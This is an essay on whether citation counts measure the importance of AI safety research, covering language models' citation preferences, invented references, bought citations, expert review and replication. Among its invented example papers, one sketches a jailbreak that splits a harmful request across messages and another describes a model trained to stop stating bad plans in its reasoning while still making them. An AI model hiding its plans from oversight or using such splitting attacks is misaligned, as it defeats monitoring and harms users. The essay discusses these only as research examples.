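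Growth differs between subjects, so a report can mislead by applying one category's figure to a whole field. Gault (2026) reports that arXiv's computer science submissions sextupled in two years. Avasthi (2026) reports the sixfold rise for the artificial intelligence category alone. This is more plausible, because Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *KnowMe Paper Radar* that computer science submissions were 36.5% higher in January–October 2026 than a year earlier.

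The LessWrong count of safety papers at the major conferences allows a similar calculation. In 2022 there were 48 new safety papers and 66 earlier ones, or 0.7 new papers per earlier one. In 2024 there were 370 new and 215 earlier, a ratio of 1.7, and in 2025 the ratio was 1.3. A safety paper from 2021 or 2022 therefore competed with few others for citations when many new authors needed papers to cite. These figures are only a rough guide because they leave out preprints and everything before 2019. Still, a funder comparing citations for a 2021 agenda and a 2025 one may mostly be measuring the growth in new papers, unless it compares each paper with others from the same year and topic.

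### References that language models choose

Some researchers now ask a language model what to cite, and models tend to choose papers that already have many citations. In *Citing Less Critically*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) took 1,746 language-processing papers from 2025 and hid the sentences that contained citations. They gave six models the sentences on either side, the section heading and the paper's title, and asked for a replacement sentence citing the same number of real papers. The papers the models chose had 1.3 to 4.5 times as many citations as those originally cited.

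The set-up probably exaggerates the gap. The models seem to have worked from memory, and every test paper was newer than their training data, so they couldn't suggest the latest work, which has few citations. The comparison also left out the 20% to 60% of their suggestions that matched no record.

Models also contrasted a cited work with the citing paper, or disputed it, less often than authors did, in 11–17% of sentences compared with 19%. The papers that authors contrast or dispute tend to be recent and less famous, averaging 322 citations, compared with 670 for works they only mention. If models write more of the reference lists, lesser-known papers may lose citations from the people who examined them most closely. The models also cited fewer papers by the authors' close collaborators, which could make a closed community look more widely read than it is.

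*How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) reports a larger preference for famous papers. The real papers that ten models suggested had median citation counts of 359 to 1,132, compared with 50 to 100 for papers in the same fields. But people also favor famous papers, so Liu and colleagues' comparison with what human authors chose to cite is fairer.

*When AI Writes, Who Gets Cited?* (Alemohammad, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested which papers AI models cite when they are not shown the real authors or citation counts. Eleven models from three companies received random sets of 30 papers, drawn from 120 on knowledge distillation, which trains a small model to imitate a larger one. The papers had real titles and abstracts but invented authors, and the models could cite at most ten from each set. If the models had no preferences, the twelve most-cited papers would have received 15.6% of the citations.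 They received between 23.3% and 30.2%, and models from different companies largely favoured the same papers. Eight experts who did part of the task showed no such shared preference, though one of them did 41 of the 53 exercises.

A paper could therefore gain citations because models favor its abstract, and using several companies' models would remove less than half the effect. Neither experiment tested safety papers separately, but there is no obvious reason they would be exempt.

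Search tools may add to the concentration. Chen and colleagues built a tool that ranks new preprints partly by their authors' reputations. In their test, papers with a recognised author were twice as likely to reach the top tenth for early citations. This supports the ranking, but if enough people choose their reading from such lists, the lists will help to cause the citations they predict.

### Invented references

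Language models also invent references. Zhao and colleagues estimated that three preprint servers and an archive of biomedical articles gained 146,932 invented references in 2025. They counted references whose titles matched nothing in several databases, then subtracted the rate from before ChatGPT, when unmatched titles were ordinary mistakes. By August 2025, invented references accounted for 0.39% of references in new arXiv preprints.

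Peer review has not kept them out of accepted papers.

| Conference | Papers with an invented reference | Share of papers |
|---|---|---|
| ACL, NAACL and EMNLP, 2024 | 20 | 0.28% |
| ACL, NAACL and EMNLP, 2025 | 275 | 2.59% |
| EMNLP 2025 alone | 154 | 3.70% |
| NeurIPS 2025 | 53 | about 1% |

The NeurIPS figure comes from GPTZero, a company that makes AI detection software. *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (Ansari, 2026) analysed the 100 references the company found. The two sets of conferences aren't strictly comparable, because Sakai and colleagues checked only references that appeared to point to arXiv or to language-processing venues. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026) found at least one invented reference in 2.3% of the papers at the 2026 SIGCSE conference on computing education.

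An invented reference usually adds nothing to anyone's count, because databases have no paper to match it to. It is more useful as a sign that nobody checked the reference list. Ansari found that 92% of the NeurIPS papers with invented references had only one or two, so the lists were mostly real. Zhao and colleagues found that the real references in affected papers also leaned towards prominent authors. These real references do raise counts, and they far outnumber the invented ones.

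This problem occurs in safety research. "Safety and Alignment in LLMs" was among the EMNLP 2025 subject areas with a higher share of affected papers, while interpretability had a lower one. Sakai and colleagues suggest that new areas such as safety struggle to find qualified reviewers. One of the invented NeurIPS references is a 2023 article on induction heads by "Nanda, N.", presumably Neel Nanda. Google Scholar has an entry for a jailbreak paper that doesn't exist, and at least two real papers cite it.

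### AI-written reviews and arXiv's response

A review can cite hundreds of papers without using any of them, so reviews that take little effort to write can easily add passing mentions. *LLM-Generated or Human-Written?* applied an AI detector to computer science papers on arXiv. The share of reviews and position papers flagged as AI-written rose from 7.4% in 2023 to 43.3% in 2025, and the share of other papers rose from 2.7% to 23.3%. A second method, based on the adjectives that models overuse, gave a smaller rise for reviews, from 12.9% to 28.2%.

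arXiv has tightened its rules four times in a year. The first change was the October 2025 ban on unpublished computer science reviews, which also covers position papers, according to arXiv's announcement, *Attention Authors* (2025). In January 2026 arXiv began to require new authors to get an endorsement from an existing one, where an academic email address had been enough. Later in the year it introduced a one-year suspension for submitting unchecked model output, such as references to papers that don't exist, as CERN Courier (2026) reports. Since October 2026 each author may submit only two papers a month and have three under consideration at once.

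The first rule missed most of the AI-written papers, since nearly six times as many were outside the review category as in it. The rule also affects some subjects more than others, and safety is among those with a high proportion of reviews. Some safety reviews will now reach arXiv late or never, so citations to a safety agenda could fall after October 2025 for reasons unrelated to its influence.

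### Bought citations

Anyone can manipulate Google Scholar's citation counts, because it counts references in almost any document that looks scholarly. For *The Google Scholar Experiment* (2014), Delgado López-Cózar, Robinson-García and Torres-Salinas wrote six fake papers under an invented name, each citing the same 129 papers by their own research group, and put them on a university web page. Google Scholar indexed the fakes, and the group gained 774 citations.

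In *Google Scholar is manipulatable*, Ibrahim, Liu and colleagues (2024) invented a scientist, had ChatGPT write 20 papers and posted them on preprint servers. Each paper cited the other 19, which gave the scientist 380 citations and an h-index of 19. Posing as a fictional author, they also bought 50 citations from a company. Under arXiv's new limit, a single author would need ten months to post 20 papers, but someone doing this can use other servers or several accounts.

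Whole papers are also for sale. Pirelli (2026), in *Opening Pandora's box*, collected more than 4,000 titles and topics offered on social media and matched them to 2,062 papers in the proceedings of 366 conferences run by the engineering society IEEE. Many of the matched papers showed signs of citation manipulation. At one conference, matched papers made up 23.5% of the total.

None of these studies is about safety research, and NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR are not IEEE conferences. There seems to be no public case of bought citations to a safety paper, though nobody seems to have looked systematically. An evaluator can check a count by listing the documents that cite an author's work and seeing whether a few of them supply most of the citations, as in the 2014 experiment, where six documents supplied all 774.

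### When a count becomes a target

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, by David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant, distinguishes several ways a measure can fail once people aim for it, some of which don't require dishonesty.

Selecting researchers by citation count is enough to make the count overstate their influence. Suppose citations and influence have a correlation of 0.5, and a funder picks researchers whose citations are two standard deviations above average. Their expected influence is only one standard deviation above average. If the funder raises the bar to three standard deviations, expected influence rises to only 1.5, so the gap widens as the funder becomes more selective.

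When citations are rewarded, people may cite themselves more, as Italian researchers did after the national assessment, or decide to write a review because reviews attract citations. Publicity can raise a paper's count without changing other researchers' work. Once enough people do these things, counts correlate less with influence, and a formula fitted to older data no longer works.

MATS, the training programme for safety researchers, has advertised its alumni's publications, their total citations and an h-index for the whole organisation. These figures show that its alumni publish and are cited, which is useful to know about a programme for newcomers. They are weak evidence that the programme is improving, however, because an organisation's total citations and h-index almost never fall. If citations per paper grew by 60% between 2024 and 2026, a programme could report that growth without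 having become any better at training people. Comparing alumni with applicants who narrowly missed a place, with both groups' figures counted on the same day, would give much better evidence of the programme's effect.

### Two codes for using metrics

The San Francisco Declaration on Research Assessment, which came out of a 2012 meeting of journal editors and publishers, mainly asks institutions and funders not to use journal impact factors to judge individual papers or researchers, or to make hiring, promotion and funding decisions. The equivalent habit in machine learning is to judge a paper's quality by its acceptance at a conference such as NeurIPS. The declaration also asks funders to state their criteria, to give a paper's content more weight than where it appeared, and to consider datasets and software as well as papers. The last point matters for safety research, where a corrected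 scoring program may have more influence than the paper describing it.

The Leiden Manifesto, which Diana Hicks, Paul Wouters and colleagues published in *Nature* in 2015, sets out ten principles for using numbers in evaluation. Numbers should support expert judgement, and evaluators should judge performance against the mission of the research, allow for differences between fields and avoid false precision. They should use several indicators, because a single one invites gaming. The people under evaluation should also be able to check the data. A safety team, for example, could check the list of citing papers and point out a missing preprint record or uncounted forum posts.

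Both codes predate ChatGPT, so neither covers references that a language model chose, but the manifesto advises evaluators to review their indicators regularly and replace them when they stop working. A funder could apply that advice by sampling citing papers from each year, recording how many used the cited work, and checking whether that share has fallen since 2023.

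## Why popular safety research may not be important safety research

An evaluator who removes invented and bought citations is left with a count of what researchers chose to cite. That may not be what makes AI systems safer. The argument for a gap between the two has three premises:

1. Researchers mostly cite work that helps with their current projects.
2. What helps depends on which models and data are available and on what reviewers like.
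3. The research that would most reduce severe risks may need other models, other data or more patient reviewers.

If all three are true, a safety paper's citations don't necessarily reflect its importance. They might still reflect it fairly well most of the time, so the size of the gap between citations and importance matters.

### Testing the premises

Citation counts may overstate how much papers help other researchers. Many citations are only background, and *In which fields are citations indicators of research quality?* mentions a tendency to cite well-known scholars, friends and editors.

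There is good evidence that working conditions affect citations. Su and colleagues found four peaks in the citations to papers submitted to ICML 2023, each around the submission deadline of a major conference. The highest was in May–July 2024, when researchers were finishing papers for NeurIPS. In *Automatic Evaluation Metrics for Artificially Generated Scientific Research*, Hoepner, Eshuijs and colleagues (2025) trained a program to guess which of two language-processing papers had more citations per month. It was right 61.5% of the time when it saw only each paper's hypothesis and 66.5% when it saw the title and abstract, compared with 50% for random guessing. A paper's question therefore helps predict its citation count, even without its results. Some of the difference in citations may be deserved, since good researchers also pick better questions.

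It is harder to test whether the most valuable safety research lies outside popular topics, because people disagree about where severe risks come from. Popular work on today's models is close to what is needed if those risks come from similar systems, but much of it is irrelevant if they come from systems that hide their aims. In the 383 papers that Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh reviewed, the largest of eight groups was about noise and outliers in data, and the smallest was about undesirable behaviour, including whether a system would let people correct it. The imbalance is probably smaller in the field as a whole, since the review left out the forums. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh also chose their "representative and influential" examples by citation count, so readers looking for important work in the review are shown popular work.

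### What makes some work popular

One cause is cumulative advantage, the tendency of citations to attract more citations. The idea is usually traced to a 1968 paper by Robert Merton. Suppose two papers are equally useful. Each year, each gains 10 citations from people who find it by searching, plus 0.4 for every citation it already has, from people who find it in reference lists. One has famous authors and gets 20 extra citations in its first year. By the end of the fifth year, it leads by about 77 citations.

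| Year | Total for the little-known authors | Total for the famous authors |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 30 |
| 2 | 24 | 52 |
| 3 | 44 | 83 |
| 4 | 71 | 126 |
| 5 | 109 | 186 |

The gap grows from 20 citations to 77. The ratio falls from 3 to 1.7, but under these assumptions it never drops below about 1.57. One year's publicity therefore gives the famous authors' paper a permanent lead of more than 50%.

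Fashion has a similar effect on whole research agendas, because the few papers that exist when a topic becomes popular receive most of the early citations.

Some work is also much easier to follow up. A student with a public benchmark and a free model might test a new variation on an attack in a month. A study of whether people can supervise an AI system on tasks they don't understand might take a year, because it needs hired judges. In a year, ten students working on attacks would then write about 120 papers that cite the original attack, while ten working on supervision would write about ten that cite the original supervision study.

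The number of researchers working on related topics also limits how many citations a paper can get. The LessWrong count of conference papers includes 657 on interpretability and 9 on control. Even if every control paper cited the best earlier work on control, that work would get only 9 citations from control papers at these conferences. Researchers may choose topics partly because they think them important, in which case a topic's popularity is some evidence of its importance. But they also choose topics in which they can publish and find jobs.

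### Would anyone miss the uncited papers?

Research that nobody uses rarely changes anything, which is an argument for counting citations. But people can use work without citing it, as OpenAI did when it trained ChatGPT with human feedback. How much this matters depends on how often little-cited papers turn out to be important, which nobody knows.

Suppose 50 of 1,000 safety papers are highly cited, and 10% of those are important, compared with 0.5% of the other 950. A highly cited paper is then twenty times as likely to be important as a little-cited one, so someone with a week to read should start with the highly cited ones. But each group contains about five important papers, so a funder who supported only highly cited work would miss nearly half of the important papers.

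### How well counts agree with experts

Defenders can also point out that citations agree with expert judgement. The best evidence comes from the Research Excellence Framework (REF), which the British government uses to distribute research money to universities. Panels of experts rate each submitted work from one to four stars for originality, significance and rigour. *In which fields are citations indicators of research quality?* compared these scores for 87,739 journal articles with citation counts adjusted for field and year. The correlation was positive in all 34 subject areas, but ranged from 0.02 to 0.57. It was highest in medicine and the natural sciences and lowest in the arts and humanities, with engineering and the social sciences mostly in between.

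In *Systematic analysis of agreement between metrics and peer review in the UK REF*, Traag and Waltman (2018) compared each university department's share of four-star work in an earlier round of the REF with its share of papers among the most cited 10% of their field and year. In physics the correlation was 0.86, about what they would expect between two panels of experts judging the same work.

In machine learning, the experts are conference reviewers. Hoepner and colleagues compared review scores with citations per month for accepted papers. *Comparative Evaluation of LLM-Based Review Paradigms for Academic Paper Quality Assessment* (2026) made a similar comparison for a small set of ICLR submissions, including rejected ones.

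| Work compared | Correlation between experts and citations |
|---|---|
| Single British articles, by field | 0.02 to 0.57 |
| University physics departments | 0.86 |
| 15,002 accepted papers from many venues | 0.19 |
| Accepted ICLR papers, 2018–2023 | 0.15 |
| Accepted NeurIPS papers, 2021–2023 | 0.09 to 0.10 |
| 126 ICLR submissions | 0.57 |

The 0.57 in the last row is an outlier, and the inclusion of rejected papers explains only part of the difference, since the correlation among accepted papers alone was still 0.43. The study kept 126 of its 232 papers, leaving out those with no citations or no matching record, and with a sample of that size the plausible range for the correlation is about 0.44 to 0.68. The much larger samples, with correlations of 0.09 to 0.19, deserve more weight. They suggest that reviewers' judgments and citation counts are only weakly related for individual machine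 learning papers.

Departments agree better than single papers because errors cancel when many papers are averaged. To see how, suppose that a paper's expert score and its citation score each equal its true quality plus an independent error. Let *B* be the variance in quality between groups of papers, *W* the variance in quality within a group, and *V* the variance of the errors. The correlation between the two averages for groups of *n* papers is

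*r*(*n*) = (*B* + *W*/*n*) ÷ (*B* + *W*/*n* + *V*/*n*)

If *B* is 0.1, *W* is 0.2 and *V* is 0.7, the correlation is 0.30 for single papers, 0.63 for groups of ten and 0.88 for groups of fifty.

But this works only if the errors differ from paper to paper. Fashion raises the counts of all the papers in an agenda together, so averaging can't remove it. If fashion adds a variance *T* to the citation averages, then

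*r*(*n*) = (*B* + *W*/*n*) ÷ √[(*B* + *W*/*n* + *V*/*n*) × (*B* + *T* + *W*/*n* + *V*/*n*)]

With *T* at 0.3, the correlation for groups of fifty papers falls from 0.88 to 0.47, and it cannot exceed 0.5 however many papers each group contains.

Traag and Waltman largely avoided this problem by comparing each paper with others in one of about 4,000 narrow fields. That is sensible for comparing two physics departments, but it would remove the difference between topics that a funder choosing between interpretability and control wants to measure. Agreement between expert judgments and citations within a field is therefore weak evidence that citations can rank safety agendas by importance.

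Totals are even less reliable than averages for this purpose. Across mathematics departments, the correlation between the number of top-rated papers and the number of highly cited papers was 0.96, but large departments have more of both. When each was measured as a share of the department's papers, the correlation was only 0.39. A large company's safety team would likewise have high totals on almost any measure, including citations.

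Even very high citation counts don't guarantee quality. None of the 34 subject areas had four-star ratings for all of its 25 most-cited articles, and in most areas those articles averaged below 3.5 stars.

### Three invented papers

An attack paper might show that users can get a chatbot to answer a harmful request by splitting it across several messages. It might then collect 3,000 citations, 2,500 of them from papers that each add a variation, such as another language or a longer conversation, and report a slightly higher success rate. The paper is very influential if those 2,500 teams would otherwise have done something else, but its importance depends on what the variations achieved. If developers used them to make later models harder to attack, the paper deserves its popularity. If the first fifty had already shown developers everything they needed, the other 2,450 added little. They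 may also have set safety research back, but only if the researchers who wrote them would otherwise have done more useful safety work.

A second paper shows that punishing a model for describing bad plans in its written reasoning teaches it to stop describing them, but not to stop making them. Its only three readers train models at the same company, and they remove the penalty. They publish nothing about it, so the paper has no citations. Hundreds of researchers later study the company's model and get results they would not have got if it had been trained with the penalty. The paper's influence is large unless the three would have dropped the penalty anyway. But its importance depends on whether it was right, and three readers might miss a mistake. An evaluator could discover its influence only by asking the people who trained the model.

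A third paper reports that a popular lie detector for language models responds to the length of an answer rather than its truth. Nearly all of the sixty groups working on the detector stop within a year. The paper gets 70 citations in its first year, 15 in its second and 2 in its fourth. A paper that people found briefly interesting and then forgot would have much the same citation record.

We can tell these apart by looking at citations to the detector. If they fall sharply after the negative result, the result probably ended the work. If they keep rising, researchers ignored it, which seems to be common. Good Science Project's *Back and Forth on the Value of Replication* describes a 1975 psychology paper on "the illusion of control". A 2021 study with over 10,800 participants, 17 times the original number, found the result didn't hold up. The 2021 study had 42 citations after four years,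 while citations to the 1975 paper had grown considerably in its fourth and fifth decades. Ankel-Peters, Fiala and Neubauer, in *Is Economics Self-Correcting?*, looked at critical comments that the *American Economic Review* published between 2010 and 2020. Other researchers barely cited the comments, and the original papers' citations didn't fall even when a comment had found a substantive problem.

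### Do people cite results that are wrong?

A safety paper can't be very important if its main result is false, except as a warning. The best-known study of whether citations favour reliable results, Serra-Garcia and Gneezy's *Nonreplicable publications are cited more than replicable ones* (2021), comes from outside machine learning. It covered 80 papers from three projects that had repeated experiments published in psychology journals, economics journals, and *Nature* and *Science*. A paper counted as replicated if the repeat found a statistically significant effect in the same direction. Papers that failed this test had on average 153 more citations by the end of 2019 than those that passed, or about 16 more a year. Experts had bet on the outcomes before the repeats, and the papers they bet against also tended to have more citations. Serra-Garcia and Gneezy suggest that reviewers set a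 lower standard for interesting results, but say they can't determine the cause from their data.

Critics have disputed the finding. Ting and Gelman (2024) pointed out in a blog post that the press release had turned 153 more citations into "153 times more". They also objected to classifying papers as replicable or not by whether a single replication passed a threshold. *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026) applied thirteen criteria to its replications and got success rates from 28.6% to 74.8%, depending on the criterion. When Serra-Garcia and Gneezy measured replicability by the size of the replicated effect instead of as a pass or fail, the link with citations was weaker and only marginally significant.

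A commenter on the blog post noted that selection alone could create the pattern, since people who organise replications might favour famous papers with surprising claims. Serra-Garcia and Gneezy chose projects that selected papers by objective criteria, partly to avoid this.

Other studies find no clear relationship between citations and replication. *Revised: Are studies that replicate cited more?* (2019) compared 99 papers from the psychology project and found no significant difference in citations between those that replicated and those that did not. *Citation counts and journal impact factors do not capture some indicators* examined 190 studies, 80 of which had replicated, and found that citations did not predict replication. The evidence is too mixed to show that unreliable results get more citations, but it gives no reason to treat a high citation count as a sign that a result is right.

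Researchers also respond slowly to failed replications. Serra-Garcia and Gneezy found that only 12% of citations made after a paper failed to replicate acknowledged the failure. Clark, Connor and Isch (2023), in *Failing to replicate predicts citation declines in psychology*, followed 228 papers before and after a failed replication and estimated that the failure reduced citations by 14%, from about 24 a year to about 21. They caution that other factors, such as wider criticism of the same line of research, may have caused the drop. Holzmeister, Camerer and colleagues (2026), in *From Replication Rates to Replication Evidence*, cite an estimate that a failed replication in the psychology project should lower the median probability that a hypothesis is true from 56% to 6%. A 14% fall in citations is small compared with that change, though people also cite doubtful results for history or contrast.

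Machine learning experiments are often cheaper to repeat than experiments on people, so researchers might find errors sooner, but there is little evidence on how often anyone checks for them. Keivan Navaie's *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) reports a pilot study of ten alignment papers: four on human feedback, three on red-teaming, two on interpretability and one on robustness. None cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an outside red-team study of its main claim.

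With only ten papers, the 95% interval runs from 0% to 27.8%, so more than a quarter of alignment papers could have such support. Navaie coded the papers alone and is preparing a study of at least 30 papers with a second coder. The measure also misses later replications, because a paper can't cite work published after it. The pilot is therefore some evidence that alignment researchers rarely arrange outside checks before publishing. To find out whether others check the results later, someone would have to read the papers that cite these ten.

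### Asking experts instead

Instead of relying on counts, a funder could ask people who know the field. Experts who bet on whether studies would replicate predicted failures well, and their predictions contained information beyond the statistical strength of the original studies. Yet reviewers from the same fields had accepted those papers. People may well see the weakness in a result and still find it interesting enough to publish, so a funder should ask a specific question with a definite answer, such as whether a finding will hold on another company's model.

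Experts answer broad questions about quality less reliably. In the 2021 REF, just over a thousand experts assessed 185,594 pieces of work in roughly a year. Two experts assessed each piece, so each expert had about 370. Many had to judge subjects they didn't know well. For example, none of the assessors for library and information science specialised in citation analysis. In 11 of the 34 panels, experts who disagreed could look at citation data, so their scores aren't a fully independent check on citation counts. In machine learning, *Comparative Evaluation of LLM-Based Review Paradigms for Academic Paper Quality Assessment* cites an analysis of 8,586 accepted ICLR papers in which review scores had no correlation (−0.003) with a measure of how far a paper disrupted earlier work. Reviewers may be poor at spotting work that changes a field's direction, or the measure may be flawed.

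Surveys that ask experts to rank safety agendas are meant as an alternative to measuring popularity, but they can also favor popular agendas if researchers rate their own work highest. Suppose 60 researchers respond, including 30 who work on interpretability and 10 who work on control, and each gives their own agenda 9 out of 10 and every other agenda 5. Interpretability then averages 7.0 and control 5.7, even though the other 20 researchers rate the two equally. Leaving out people's scores for their own agenda makes both averages 5.0.

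However, experts don't always favour their own field. In the survey by Mosbach and colleagues, people who worked on interpretability rated its effect on progress lower than others did. But the survey covered only that field, so it can't show how interpretability compares with other safety work. A ranking survey should publish each group's answers separately, because a disagreement between specialists and outsiders may be more useful to a funder than the average.

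### What a perfect count would leave out

If a database correctly recorded every citation and its purpose, including citations in forum posts, an evaluator would know exactly who had used a paper. To measure the paper's influence, the evaluator would also have to know what those people would have done without it.

Suppose 40 papers a month use and cite a new method for testing models, so it has 2,000 citations after 50 months. Another group was three months from publishing the same method, and would have received nearly all of those citations if the first paper had not existed. The first paper's influence was limited to giving the field the method three months early, which affected roughly 120 papers and the work that grew out of them. A second method has only 200 citations, but nobody else would have thought of it for five years, so most of the work that cites it would not have existed in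 that form. A perfectly accurate citation count would still rank the first method ten times as high.

Researchers who study citations face the same difficulty. In *Do Replications Receive Fewer Citations?*, Coupé, Logchies and Reed (2024) wanted to know how many citations researchers lose by doing replications instead of original research. They could count the citations to each replication but not to the paper its authors might have written instead, so they estimated the missing number in three ways, two from the author's point of view and one from the journal's. Clark and colleagues estimated their missing number from each paper's own record before the failed replication. A new paper has no earlier record, so researchers can't estimate its influence this way.

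Independent arXiv papers that reported the same result within a few months can show that a paper was replaceable. Finding none is weaker evidence that it wasn't, because another group close to the result may have dropped its project when the first paper came out.
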